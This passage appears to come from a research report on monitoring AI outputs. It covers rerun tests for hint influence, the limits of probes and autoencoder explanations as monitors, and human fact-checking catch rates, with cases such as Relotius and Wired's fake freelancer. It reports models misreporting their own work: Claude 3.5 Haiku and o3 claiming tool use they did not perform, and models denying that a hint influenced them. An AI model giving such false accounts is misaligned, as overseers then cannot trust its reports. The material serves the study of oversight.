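Rerunning the model without the hint tests whether the hint mattered, whatever explanation the model gives. Because a model's answers vary, one rerun is rarely enough. Suppose a model chooses D in 90 of 100 runs with the professor's opinion and in 10 of 100 runs without it. At most about 10 of those 90 answers would have been D anyway, so the hint decided at least about 80 of them, or 89%.

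If the counts are 60 with a weaker hint and 40 without it, the same reasoning guarantees only that the hint decided at least 20 of the 60 answers. If the model denies the hint's influence in all 60, at least a third of those denials are false, but the monitor can't tell which ones.

The monitor also has to know what to remove. Researchers who plant a hint know where it is, but an ordinary prompt may contain 20 sentences that could each have influenced the answer. Removing them one at a time takes 20 sets of reruns. This can still miss the cause if either of two sentences would be enough to produce the answer, because removing one leaves the other in place. Testing every pair takes another 190 sets, and there are more than a million possible combinations of the 20 sentences.

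Claims about actions are usually easier to check. In another version of the cosine problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, although it didn't have one. A monitor with a list of the model's tools could reject the claim immediately. In 2025, the research group Transluce reported that OpenAI's o3 also claimed to have taken actions it hadn't.

If the model does have a calculator, the monitor needs a log of tool calls to check whether the model used it. A person who sees only the final answer doesn't have this log. A complete log with no calculator call shows that the model didn't use the calculator, whereas a web search that finds nothing is inconclusive.

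Even a complete log can't show whether the model used what it found. A model may open a company's annual report and then give a revenue figure from memory. To test this, the monitor can rerun the task with a copy of the report that gives a different revenue figure. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably isn't relying on the report.

### Mechanisms that respond identically

Rerunning a model without a hint or with an altered document shows how its answer responds to a change in what it reads. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what such tests can reveal. It compares a mechanism that uses the reasoning it states with one whose stated reasoning plays no part in producing the answer. If both respond identically to every change, no detector that sees only the changes and responses can tell them apart. This is a version of the earlier argument about monitors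 whose input is the same in two worlds.

For example, the school method of addition and the method that Claude 3.5 Haiku used both give 95 for 36 + 59. If both are carried out correctly, they also give the same answer for every other pair of numbers, so a monitor could try thousands of sums without learning which method the model uses.

Mistakes might sometimes reveal whether the model carried digits or estimated the sum. If it answered 105, that would suggest a high estimate, since forgetting to carry can't make a sum too large. An answer of 85 could come from either a forgotten carry or a low estimate.

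The theorem applies only when the responses are identical, and it doesn't show how often this happens in real models. Additional tests can distinguish some mechanisms that look alike at first. For example, researchers edit a model's written reasoning, or cut it short, to see whether the final answer changes. Customers could do this only if the service shows them the reasoning and lets them alter it.

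The theorem doesn't cover detectors that read hidden states, such as the one Mohammad and colleagues built. They compared it with existing detectors of unfaithful reasoning on 14,996 pieces of written reasoning from eight models. All the existing detectors lost at least 0.15 in AUROC when the language, subject or model changed. In a new language, one fell from 0.77 to 0.48, which is no better than guessing. Detectors moved from open models to commercial services, which most outside monitors need to check, scored only 0.52 to 0.60.

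The verdicts were also unstable. More than 80% of the inconsistency came from random variation between runs rather than changes in language, subject or model, and averaging over four runs largely solved this. On the paper's overall consistency score, the new detector reached 0.72, while the best existing detector reached 0.67 on a single run and 0.71 with four runs combined. The new detector also declined to judge 51% of the cases. Reading hidden states may avoid the theorem's limit in principle, but in this experiment it did barely better than repeating a simpler test.

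### Tools that put internals into words

A probe returns only a score, so researchers have also built tools that describe hidden states in English, like those behind Anthropic's production monitors. One design, the natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models trained together.

1. The first model receives a hidden state from the model under observation and writes a short explanation of it.
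2. The second model receives only that explanation and tries to reconstruct the hidden state.
3. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ point in nearly the same direction as the original $h$, which means minimizing

$$1 - \cos(\hat{h}, h)$$

Denamganaï proves that an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the explanation is true. Suppose the first model wrote "the hint changed the answer" whenever the hint had no effect, and "the hint had no effect" whenever it changed the answer. If the second model learned this reversed code, the reconstruction would be just as accurate, but a person who took the explanations literally would be wrong every time.

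Real pairs begin with training on ordinary English explanations, so a complete reversal is unlikely. But there is evidence that false explanations can survive training. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which one pair started from implausible explanations and another from normal ones. They reconstructed the hidden states almost equally well, accounting for 68% and 70% of the variation. A judge model found only 0.7% of the first pair's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal pair's, which is also very low.

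Denamganaï tested how useful the explanations are to a monitor, using 96 conversations for Qwen2.5 7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true descriptions, such as what the user asked for, and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two details changed. A judge model had to pick the true description after reading either the conversation or the autoencoder's explanation.

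Some false descriptions look wrong even without evidence, so Denamganaï also gave the judge evidence from an unrelated conversation. If $A$ is the judge's AUROC with the right evidence and $A_0$ its AUROC with the unrelated evidence, the gain from the evidence is

$$\frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The judge scored 0.615 with Qwen's explanations and 0.563 with unrelated ones, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12%. With Gemma's explanations, the gain was about 25% of the possible improvement. When the judge read the conversation itself, the gain was 92% to 100%.

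The explanations did convey the general subject. When the false descriptions came from other conversations, the judge scored 0.857 with Qwen's explanations. The judge could usually tell which conversation an explanation belonged to, but not whether a detail was right.

The 92% to 100% figures are somewhat inflated because Denamganaï used another model with access to the conversation to remove unsuitable false descriptions. The large gap is still expected, because a hidden state is computed from the conversation and can't contain more information than the conversation about facts that the conversation settles. A monitor that reads only the text therefore has the better evidence for those facts.

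The hint experiment tests whether a hint caused the model's answer, which no one can tell from the conversation alone. If Qwen answers B without a hint and D when the hint says a professor favors D, the hint caused the change. Denamganaï also ran a control in which the professor favored B, the model's original choice, and the model still answered B. The model gives the hinted answer in both conversations, so telling the two cases apart requires the run without a hint.

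A monitor could get many of these cases right without any information about the model's processing. Hints that changed the answer always pointed to a wrong option, while hints in the controls often pointed to the right one. Guessing that every wrong hint was decisive gave an AUROC of 0.82 on MMLU. Denamganaï therefore also scored the monitors on cases where every hint was wrong, where this strategy is useless.

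| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, MMLU (AUROC) | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Probe, WMDP (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Best monitor reading explanations (gain) | 8% or less | 8% or less |
| Judge reading the conversation, wrong hints only (gain) | 17% | 4% |
| Explanations that mention a hint | 0 of 465 | 0 of 630 |

The probe results show that the hidden states contain information about whether the hint caused the answer. The probe might also have benefited from guessing which hints were wrong. That can't help on the MMLU questions that Qwen got wrong on its own, and the probe still scored 0.84 on those, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.96). Denamganaï chose the position for reading Qwen's hidden states because the probe worked best there, which favors the probe. The same position worked even better for Gemma, so this choice probably doesn't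 explain the result.

The explanations contained almost none of the information. They described the question and its subject but never mentioned the hint, though explanations written at some other point in the text might have. Denamganaï also tried an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about hidden states, and it did no better. But it received only the general request "Describe this text." Asking it directly whether the hint had changed the answer would be a fairer test.

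In this experiment, the most useful evidence for a monitor comes from running the model without the hint, which any customer can do without access to internals. Denamganaï used these runs to establish the correct answers. The probe was trained to predict the results of these runs, and it was often wrong. It would be useful mainly when reruns are too expensive or when nobody knows which part of the prompt to remove.

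These tools can also make false claims. Denamganaï quotes an evaluation by Blank and colleagues in which nearly every explanation from an autoencoder contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. A monitor that uses such a tool to detect confabulation therefore also has to verify the tool's claims.

Internals are more promising for learning about a model's training. Denamganaï describes work by Karvonen and colleagues in which activation oracles recovered secrets that developers had trained into a model but that didn't appear in the conversation. Someone who has only the conversation may have no evidence of such a secret, but the model's hidden states also depend on what it learned in training.

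Claims about what a model plans or intends are harder to test. An experimenter can remove a hint from a prompt and see what changes, but Denamganaï knows of no comparable way to establish what a model intended and left such claims untested.

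## Accuracy audits and error-detection studies of human checkers

The share of errors that magazine fact-checkers catch would be a useful benchmark for outside monitors. No published study appears to measure it, even though *Time* hired the first such checkers in the 1920s. Researchers have counted the errors that newspapers print, the corrections that one magazine's checkers made to a single issue, and the planted mistakes that scientific reviewers find. These counts give only indirect evidence of how many errors a fact-checking desk catches.

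### How a fact-checking desk works

A fact-checking desk has people other than the writer verify a text before publication. Nieman Storyboard's *How to work with fact checkers* (2025) describes the traditional paper-based procedure.

1. The checker works from a double-spaced printout, with a highlight and a number on every verifiable fact and quotation.
2. Each number refers to an entry in a source list. The entry is either a document with the relevant facts highlighted or a person with a phone number.
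3. The desk compares the facts with the documents and calls the people to confirm what the article attributes to them.

The German news magazine *Der Spiegel* has a particularly large fact-checking department. Janssen's *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting* describes the rules of the department, which he headed and which employed about 70 specialists, many with doctorates. Checkers underline each verifiable statement and mark it as correct, incorrect or not verifiable. They start with the author's research material but look for other, preferably better, sources, and they read the original study instead of the press release. The author can refuse a correction, but the checker records the refusal. After the author revises the text, the checker goes through it again to look for new errors.

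When time is short, the checkers start with dates, names, job titles and quotations. They also check whether the text contradicts itself and whether its sources are current and trustworthy. Under the magazine's 1949 guidelines, staff were to leave out doubtful information rather than risk an error. Checkers can be this strict because a false alarm usually removes only a sentence from the article.

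*Der Spiegel*'s checkers aren't complete outsiders. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside the World's Largest Fact Checking Operation* (2010), the fact-checking department's deputy head, Axel Pult, said the same people helped writers with research early in the week and checked the articles on Thursday and Friday. He saw no conflict of interest, since writers also find a lot of material themselves, and he thought knowing the sources beforehand was an advantage. But a checker who helped choose a source has already decided to trust it, which could make the source's mistakes harder to notice.

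*The New Yorker* asks its writers for the press clippings they used and their sources' phone numbers, according to another article in the Columbia Journalism Review. Columbia Journalism Review's *How fact checking and reporting mix* reports that the magazine's checkers review everything it prints, including poems, fiction and captions. They did not always discuss quotations with the people quoted. Sarah Smith, then managing editor of the *New York Times Magazine*, says in Netzwerk Recherche's *Fact-Checking*, the proceedings of a 2010 conference, that this changed after a long libel case over quotations in a 1983 profile. Checkers now go over the content and context of a quotation with the speaker, though not necessarily the exact words.

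Copy editors have a different job. They correct spelling, grammar and style and may look up a name or a date, but they don't normally call the people in the story. Organizations such as PolitiFact also differ, because they check public claims after publication. They usually can't see the author's notes or change the text, so they are closer to outside monitors. Many are short of money. *The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society* reports significant funding cuts since early 2025 and a turn toward AI tools to speed up the work.

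### Audits that ask the people in the story

Most of the evidence on newspaper errors comes from asking the people named in the stories. Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota began these audits in 1936 by mailing 1,000 items from three Minneapolis newspapers to people named in them and asking what was wrong. Jonathan Stray reproduces a table of eight such audits up to 2005, in which people reported errors in 41% to 61% of stories.

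The largest of these audits, by Scott Maier (2005), covered 4,800 stories from 14 US newspapers. In *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012) repeated it with 1,000 stories from five regional newspapers in each country. They sent each story to its main source with a questionnaire that listed types of error and asked for a severity rating from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

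Sources found at least one factual error in 48% of the US stories, 60% of the Swiss ones and 52% of the Italian ones. The table shows the percentage of stories with each of the most common types of error, along with dates for comparison. The last column, which is not from the audits, suggests what evidence would usually settle whether a story contains that type of error.

| Error | US | Swiss | Italian | Evidence that would usually settle it |
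|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | 21.0 | 26.5 | 22.1 | The speaker or a recording |
| Wrong headline | 14.7 | 26.6 | 26.6 | Often the article itself |
| Wrong number | 12.9 | 12.4 | 14.9 | A document |
| Misspelling | 10.0 | 12.9 | 13.6 | A dictionary |
| Wrong job title | 8.5 | 11.6 | 13.6 | The person or an employer's website |
| Wrong name | 3.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | The person or a public record |
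| Wrong date | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 | A document or a participant |

A search often can't catch misquotation, the most common factual error in the US audit. If a reporter misquotes someone from a phone interview, the only evidence may be the reporter's notes and the speaker's memory. A fact-checker who calls the speaker has a chance of catching the error.

The sources did not consider most errors serious. On average, they rated the severity of factual errors at 2.8 in the US and 2.5 in Switzerland. Swiss sources rated wrong names as the most severe factual error, at 3.6, and wrong headlines at only 2.4.

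Sources also reported "subjective" errors, meaning information that was technically correct but misleading, in 46.5% of US stories and 55.5% of Swiss ones. The most common complaint was that the story left out essential information (28% of US stories and 34.5% of Swiss ones). As with the biography of Mary I, a checker who confirms each statement in such a story would find nothing wrong.

### How far the audits can be trusted

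In the US, 68% of sources returned the questionnaire, compared with 50% in Switzerland and 15% in Italy. The US error rate could be anywhere from 33%, if none of the nonrespondents would have reported an error, to 65%, if all of them would have. The same calculation gives 30% to 80% for Switzerland and 8% to 93% for Italy. Porlezza and colleagues call the Italian results exploratory at best. The difference between the US and Switzerland is statistically significant, but the test accounts only for chance in the sample, not for who chose to answer.

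The sources who did reply were also judging stories about themselves. In a 1982 study, Tillinghast found so little agreement between sources and reporters that he attributed many of the alleged errors to differences of opinion. Blankenburg had earlier found that sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally. Sources also rarely blamed themselves. When asked why an error had occurred, about a quarter said that the reporter hadn't understood the subject, while only 0.9% in the US and 1.7% in Switzerland said that a source had provided wrong information, figures that are probably too low.

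The audits count some complaints that aren't errors, but they also miss some errors because each story went to only one source, who may know nothing about the other people and figures in it. A company spokesman can tell that his title is wrong but may have no idea that the reporter misquoted a customer.

An alternative is to compare stories with official records. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *Getting the Facts Straight in a Digital Era*, object that few newspaper stories have such a record and that official records can be wrong. Still, an independent check gave a similar result to the audits. Researchers in Ireland fact-checked 54 newspaper items themselves in 2009 and found at least one error in 29 (54%). The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, but the result makes it less likely that the audits merely reflect how touchy sources are.

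### Errors that never reach the corrections column

Maier also studied how often newspapers correct such errors. For a study he presented in 2007, he took 3,600 stories from ten US newspapers. He counted only "hard" errors, such as wrong names and addresses, and assumed that the sources were right about them. According to Slate, about 69% of the sources answered, and they identified 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of those stories, or 1.9%. No newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

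One reason is that few people complain. Of the roughly 1,220 sources who had found an error, 130 (about 11%) said they had asked for a correction, and the rest apparently didn't report it. Asking didn't help much either. Those 130 requests led to four corrections (3%), compared with a correction rate of 1.7% for stories whose main source hadn't asked. Newswatch's *New revelation* gives some possible explanations from Maier, including that sources didn't know whom to contact or that journalists disagreed that there was an error.

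The study shows that participants can know about an error for years without any public record of it. Anyone who later searches the newspaper's archive will find the wrong job title and nothing that contradicts it. This is a problem for retrieval verification, which may treat that archive as evidence. Mistakes also spread between publications. In a 1999 German study, Barbara Baerns found that about 90% of news agency reports were correct, but that newspapers multiplied the errors in the rest instead of correcting them.

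The number of corrections is also a poor measure of accuracy. *The New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate attributes the increase to the newspaper inviting readers to report errors by email and a toll-free number, rather than to worse reporting. A company that counts user complaints to estimate how often its model confabulates would have the same problem, since a better complaints form could make the model look worse.

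### Why none of this gives a desk's catch rate

Most of the newspapers in these audits had no fact-checking desk. Smith estimated in 2010 that the United States had fewer than a thousand professional fact-checkers, and they worked mainly for magazines. Porlezza and colleagues write that at least two full-time editors traditionally edited a US newspaper story before publication, while reporters at European newspapers tended to review one another's work. The audits therefore count the errors left after ordinary editing and can't show how many of them a fact-checking desk would have caught.

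Janssen cites a 2008 University of Hamburg thesis that counted every correction *Der Spiegel*'s checkers made in a single issue, 1,153 in total. Leaving out spelling and style, 449 were mistakes and 400 were imprecise passages, and more than 85% of these were relevant or very relevant. This is good evidence that checkers find a great deal to correct, even in the work of experienced journalists, but the thesis didn't count the errors they missed.

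A desk's catch rate is the same as a detector's recall, so it depends on both the errors caught and the errors missed. If the desk caught 449 mistakes, its rate would be 90% if 50 more remained in the printed issue, and 50% if another 449 did. The newspaper audits don't show how many the desk missed, because they cover different publications and count stories with errors rather than individual errors, as judged by one source per story.

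A magazine could estimate what share of errors its checkers catch by having two people check the same articles separately. Suppose one finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second checker found half of the first one's errors. If the second checker's 30 errors are also half of all the errors, the articles contain about 60. Together the two found 50 different errors, or about 83% of that total. This estimate is too optimistic if both checkers tend to miss the same errors, which is also why two similar judge models add less than two different ones. Both checkers would probably miss an invented private conversation, and the estimated total would then omit it too.

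Another test is to see what happens when a publication cuts its fact-checking, but the evidence is anecdotal. *Time* cut back its checking in the 1990s to save money. According to Poynter (2012), its chief of reporters said within months that the magazine had printed some bad errors that the old system would have prevented. She gave no count, and because she was in charge of checking, she had an interest in defending it.

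Bertram Weiß, who helped plan the 2010 conference, listed several questions about desks that he considered open, including which errors get through, which ones the checking introduces, and whether writers become careless because they expect someone else to find their mistakes. Such carelessness would make the number of corrections misleading in another way, since a desk could correct more errors partly because its writers made more.

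### Reviewers who read papers with planted errors

When researchers plant errors in a text, they know how many they planted and can measure what share checkers find. The best-known experiments involve peer reviewers, the researchers who advise scientific journals on whether to publish a paper. In 1998, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn inserted eight errors into a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two of the eight errors, and 16% mentioned none. Nobody found more than five, as *The Peer Review Process* also reports.

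Schroter and colleagues ran a larger experiment in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). They randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the major errors. Training made little difference.

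The averages hide large differences between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of noticing each of the nine errors independently, the standard deviation would be about 1.4. Differences in difficulty between the errors can't explain the excess, because they would make the counts less spread out. Some reviewers were therefore probably better or more careful than others, so it matters who does the checking as well as how many people do it.

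Adding reviewers should still help. If three reviewers each find 29% of the errors and their misses are independent, together they find 64%. Errors that almost everyone overlooks would remain.

Evidence on particular types of error is thin. In a study with a fictitious manuscript, 68% of reviewers failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*. The 32% who did notice is close to the average detection rate for major errors in the *BMJ* experiments, although one might expect this to be among the first things a reviewer checks. Reviewers did even worse at noticing omissions. In a study cited in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials.

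These percentages probably understate what a fact-checking desk would achieve on ordinary facts. A peer reviewer gives an overall opinion of a paper and doesn't normally check it line by line or call anyone. The planted errors were mostly faults of method, which take judgment to find, whereas finding a wrong date takes only a reliable source. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may also see no reason to list the other eight, so a report can mention fewer errors than the reviewer noticed.

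However, the experiments give reason for caution about relying on expert readers who don't check sources. The web-searching system that labelled Obeso and colleagues' training data caught 81% of planted errors, though those errors were too different from the ones in the experiments for a fair comparison between people and machines. Still, the gap in detection rates is consistent with the difference between reading a text for plausibility and looking up each claim.

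Expertise alone was also not enough in the closest available test on AI-written text, where Huang and colleagues' specialists judged only about 61% of claims correctly. Unlike the peer reviewers, these specialists knew exactly which claim to check, but their task was harder than confirming someone's job title.

### When fact-checkers disagree

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which statements are false, and professional fact-checkers often disagree about this. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* reports a preliminary study in which human fact-checkers agreed with one another about the accuracy of claims 64% of the time. An early 2025 version of xAI's chatbot Grok agreed with them about 55% of the time.

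If the only possible verdicts are "true" and "false" and two checkers agree on 64 of 100 claims, exactly one of them is wrong on each of the other 36. Even if they are right every time they agree, they make 36 errors in 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy can't exceed 82%. Grok's 55% also looks less bad given that another human checker would have scored only 64%.

The disagreement may be less serious when checkers use a graded scale, because "false" and "mostly false" count as different verdicts even though both warn the reader. Fact-checking organizations also choose claims that are worth arguing about, which are often vague or partly true. Checkers should agree much more often on names and dates, which are mainly what magazine fact-checkers verify.

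Human checkers also flag statements that are true. PolitiFact reviewed Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, and said its statement that physics is traditionally the first prize presented at the Nobel ceremony was false, at least in recent years. Caulfield, in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, calls this a hallucination "that wasn't". The disagreement may depend partly on what "traditionally" means.

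One mistaken flag is not enough to estimate how often human checkers flag something wrongly, and the average scores from the peer-review experiments count only the errors that reviewers found. Without a false-alarm rate, we cannot calculate what share of a human checker's flags are right or compare that share with an automatic detector's.

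## Cases in which fabrications passed editors and fact-checkers

Scandals can't be used to estimate the catch rate missing from the audits, but they show in some detail how false text gets past editors and fact-checkers. In some cases, fact-checkers examined the text and missed the fabrication. In others, they never received the text, so those cases reveal little about how well fact-checking works.

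### Claas Relotius at *Der Spiegel*

Relotius wrote or contributed to about 60 pieces for *Der Spiegel* and its website, first as a freelancer and from April 2017 on staff. He specialized in reportage, a narrative form built on scenes and characters, and won about 40 awards. In December 2018 the magazine announced that he had made up much of his work. Fehrle, a member of the three-person commission the magazine appointed, later wrote in *The Relotius Scandal* that almost all of Relotius's texts were wrong in part or completely false.

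Relotius invented people as well as scenes. One celebrated story presented a Syrian boy and girl in Turkey as orphaned siblings. Columbia Journalism Review's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019) reports that the boy's mother was alive and working in a furniture store, and that the girl, if she exists, isn't his sister. Relotius also claimed to have phoned the parents of the American football player Colin Kaepernick. For a cover story on climate change, he described the Pacific nation of Kiribati, where he had never been.

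Press reports at the time said that Der Spiegel had 60 fact-checkers. *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the final report of the magazine's commission, puts the research department at about 80 people, about 50 of whom verified texts. Specialists normally checked stories in their own fields, but Relotius's section had a single checker with a half-time assistant for every subject and every part of the world. The checker seldom consulted his specialist colleagues, who noticed that his manuscripts often had very few corrections on them.

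The desk's policy was also to take a lot on trust. The editor Ullrich Fichtner wrote in the magazine's first account of the affair that on-the-ground reporting rests on "fundamental trust" in the reporter (quoted in the blogger ayjay's *advice for Der Spiegel*). Clemens Höges, another senior journalist there, said that a checker can hardly verify, for example, what a man in the desert did one night. The rules were softer for reportage than for news and required only limited checking of descriptions of places and social settings. A checker at *The New Yorker* would have called the subjects of articles, but a *Der Spiegel* spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that the magazine's process didn't include contacting them.

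Relotius exploited this trust. He asked the checker to look again at minor details and told him not to bother with others because the local police had supplied them. When something was contradictory or impossible to verify, he cited his own observations or files he claimed to have read on the spot. He also registered false email addresses and Facebook accounts for invented sources. The commission documented his attempts to interfere with the online publication or English translation of six texts. A translation would have let more of the people he described read the articles.

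### How a colleague exposed him

Juan Moreno, a freelancer, had to write a story with Relotius about migrants at the US-Mexico border. Relotius wrote the part about an American militia and called its main character Chris Jaeger. When Moreno saw the layout with its photographs, he searched the American press and found that *The New York Times* had identified the same man as Chris Maloof. He warned the fact-checker, who replied that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author.

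Moreno then took his evidence to the head of the section, who passed it to Relotius for a written reply. The commission pointed out that an editor could have contacted Maloof through his Instagram profile, which Moreno had supplied, but nobody did. Two weeks after Moreno's first call about the fabrication, the magazine printed the cover story with the invented scenes from Kiribati.

Moreno had meanwhile gone to Arizona at his own expense. He filmed Maloof and another militia member, Tim Foley, and both said they didn't know Relotius. Maloof showed the camera the backs of his hands, which lacked the tattoos Relotius had described.

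Relotius answered with an altered email from Foley's wife that appeared to confirm his visit, and Fichtner found it strong enough to cast doubt on the videos. Moreno had a friend create an email address one digit away from that of another supposed militia member, then used it to send the editors an absurd message about killing three Mexicans, which showed how easily anyone could fake such proof. On 13 December staff opened Relotius's work account and found the altered email, and he confessed the same day.

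The editors mistakenly sought confirmation from Relotius, the person under suspicion. A monitor makes the same mistake if it relies on a model's own account of where a figure came from. But Relotius was deceiving people on purpose and worked to defeat each check. A model that confabulates usually isn't doing this, so ordinary checks may work better on it.

### Details that the desk could have checked

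Some of the fabrications could be checked without going to Arizona. In 2017 Relotius portrayed Fergus Falls, a small town in Minnesota, as full of gun owners afraid of immigrants. He wrote that the local cinema was still selling out the two-year-old film *American Sniper*. Hmm Daily's *Finally a good story about a Trump voter safari* (2018) calls this the easiest claim in the story to check. Two residents, Michele Anderson and Jake Krohn, checked it along with many of the story's other claims and found that the film hadn't played there since its only run in 2015.

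Relotius also reported a sign at the edge of town reading "Mexicans Keep Out". The blogger ayjay argues that such details seemed believable in Hamburg because they matched what educated Germans already thought of rural Americans. This is a guess about what the checkers were thinking, but judge models fail in a similar way when they share the writer's misconceptions.

The commission's review supports the criticism of the desk. It found that the checker had made glaring mistakes, even by the softer rules for reportage, and had missed many factual errors that together might have raised suspicion. The department's managers conceded that very careful work could have uncovered the fabrications, but only if someone had first doubted Relotius. The desk therefore missed errors in facts it could have looked up, while most of the invented scenes were things it had never undertaken to verify.

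The fact-checking desk may even have protected Relotius. In April 2017 a television team from the same company found a boy in Iraq who was a main character in one of his stories. The boy had a different name, was in a different prison and probably wasn't the brother of the other main character. The team questioned Relotius but didn't investigate further, partly because they assumed that the desk had checked the story.

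### *Wired* and "Margaux Blanchard"

In 2025, *Wired* published a story about couples who marry in online spaces such as Minecraft, written by a freelancer using the name Margaux Blanchard. The story quoted several people who don't appear to exist, and *Wired*'s research desk hadn't properly checked it.

According to *Wired*'s account, quoted by Tobitt in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, the edit went smoothly and the writer answered notes promptly. Problems arose a few days after publication, when she couldn't provide enough information for the payment system and insisted on PayPal or a check. An editor ran the story through two programs that detect AI-written text, and both rated it as probably human. After further correspondence and a closer look at the details, the magazine concluded that the story was an AI fabrication. It retracted the story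 after more work by the head of the research desk.

*Wired* admitted that the story had received neither a proper fact-check nor a final edit by a more senior editor, although stories by new contributors should generally get both. The case is therefore evidence of a gap in the procedure, not evidence that those checks would have missed the fabrication.

The AI-text detectors were unsuited to checking whether the story was true. They estimate whether a machine wrote a text, and both people and models can write true or false stories. If *Wired*'s conclusion is right, both detectors were also wrong about who wrote this one.

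Payment details have exposed at least one other supposed author. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI journalism mistakes* that the *Mississippi Free Press* became suspicious of a columnist when the name on an invoice didn't match the byline. An invoice requires a real person with an account, which is harder to invent than a quotation, but it doesn't show whether the article is true.

Several editors turned Blanchard down before publication, mostly after simple checks:

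- One looked up the titles of two academic papers she had sent as samples of her work. Other people had written them, and she had pasted her name over theirs.
- Another sent her a hypothetical example of the kind of source he or she had in mind. Blanchard replied that she would interview that source, along with several people who, a quick search showed, didn't exist.
- Jacob Furedi, who runs the newsletter *Dispatch*, received a pitch about a former mining town called Gravemont. As Joshi, in *The fake journalist and AI writing our news*, recounts, he grew suspicious when he tried to find out more.

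The hypothetical source worked much like the hints researchers plant in a model's prompt. The editor knew the source was imaginary, so a promise to interview it had to be false.

Publication made later checks less likely. The editor who looked up the academic papers said he might have believed Blanchard if he had first seen her name in well-known magazines. Her articles also appeared in *Business Insider* and *Index on Censorship*. The *Index* article quoted named experts who had no online profiles, according to Press Gazette's *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*. A missing profile is weak evidence that any one expert was invented, since many real people can't be found online, but it is a good reason to ask for a phone number.

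### Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*

Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth came out in May 2026 with 26 quotations that did not hold up when later checked. He had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. He says in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026) that the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that editors and proofreaders challenged his citations.

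The exposure began five days after publication. Benjamin Mullin, a media reporter at *The New York Times*, asked for the source of one quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Mullin's newspaper then contacted people quoted elsewhere in the book. Its report, reprinted as Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, describes several kinds of error:

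| Person quoted | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | She never said it |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Neither quotation is in the book cited, and she disagrees with them |
| Meredith Broussard, professor | The words are hers, but from a radio interview and not the book cited |
| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | The first part is genuine, but he hadn't said the second part verbatim |

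Rosenbaum says editors caught the conspicuous errors, such as dead links and false identifiers, while some that "read cleanly" survived. He takes responsibility for those, but he benefits from this account because it makes them look hard to catch. The account is also true almost by definition, since the errors that survive editing are the ones editors didn't find suspicious.

The examples support him only in part, because the errors were plausible but easy to check. McIntyre said that the ideas in the passages the newspaper flagged were consistent with his work, so even a well-informed reader might have accepted them. But a search of Barrett's book would have shown that the two quotations weren't in it, and a text message from Swisher settled her case.

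Checking a modest sample of quotations would probably have revealed the problem. The book has more than 400 citations. If it had exactly 400 quotations, 26 of them bad, an editor who traced 30 at random to their sources would have had about an 88% chance of hitting at least one bad one. The editorial rounds Rosenbaum describes evidently didn't include such a check, or it wasn't thorough. The case shows that a lot of editing can miss false quotations, but it doesn't test the work of a magazine fact-checking desk that calls the people quoted.

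Rosenbaum's own essay contains a small example of the same problem. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply as a quotation. A chatbot's statement about its developer isn't evidence of the developer's position, even if it sounds sensible.

### The Poilievre quotation

*The New York Times* had made a similar mistake itself a month earlier. On 14 April 2026, its Canada bureau chief quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the article attributed the remark to a speech in March and ran in print on page A7. The newspaper corrected it on 1 May.

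The editors' note, reproduced by Willison (2026), explains that an AI tool had summarized Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. The corrected article quotes a speech from April, in which he didn't use the word about those politicians. The note says the reporter should have checked the tool's output but doesn't mention any other check, so it is unclear whether an editor tried to verify the quotation.

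A reader seems to have noticed the fabrication first. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* describes a reply to the reporter on Bluesky on 15 April, 16 days before the correction. The fabrication was particularly easy to check because a party leader's public speech usually leaves a recording or a transcript. A missing record is therefore stronger evidence of fabrication than it would be for a private remark.

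### Invented references that passed peer review

The 100 faulty references from papers at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, most of them invented outright, got through peer review. Peer reviewers don't normally look up every reference, so most of these were probably never checked.

Reviewers understandably don't look up references. At two minutes each, checking 40 would take 80 minutes, and nearly all of them would turn out to be real. A program can do most of this work.

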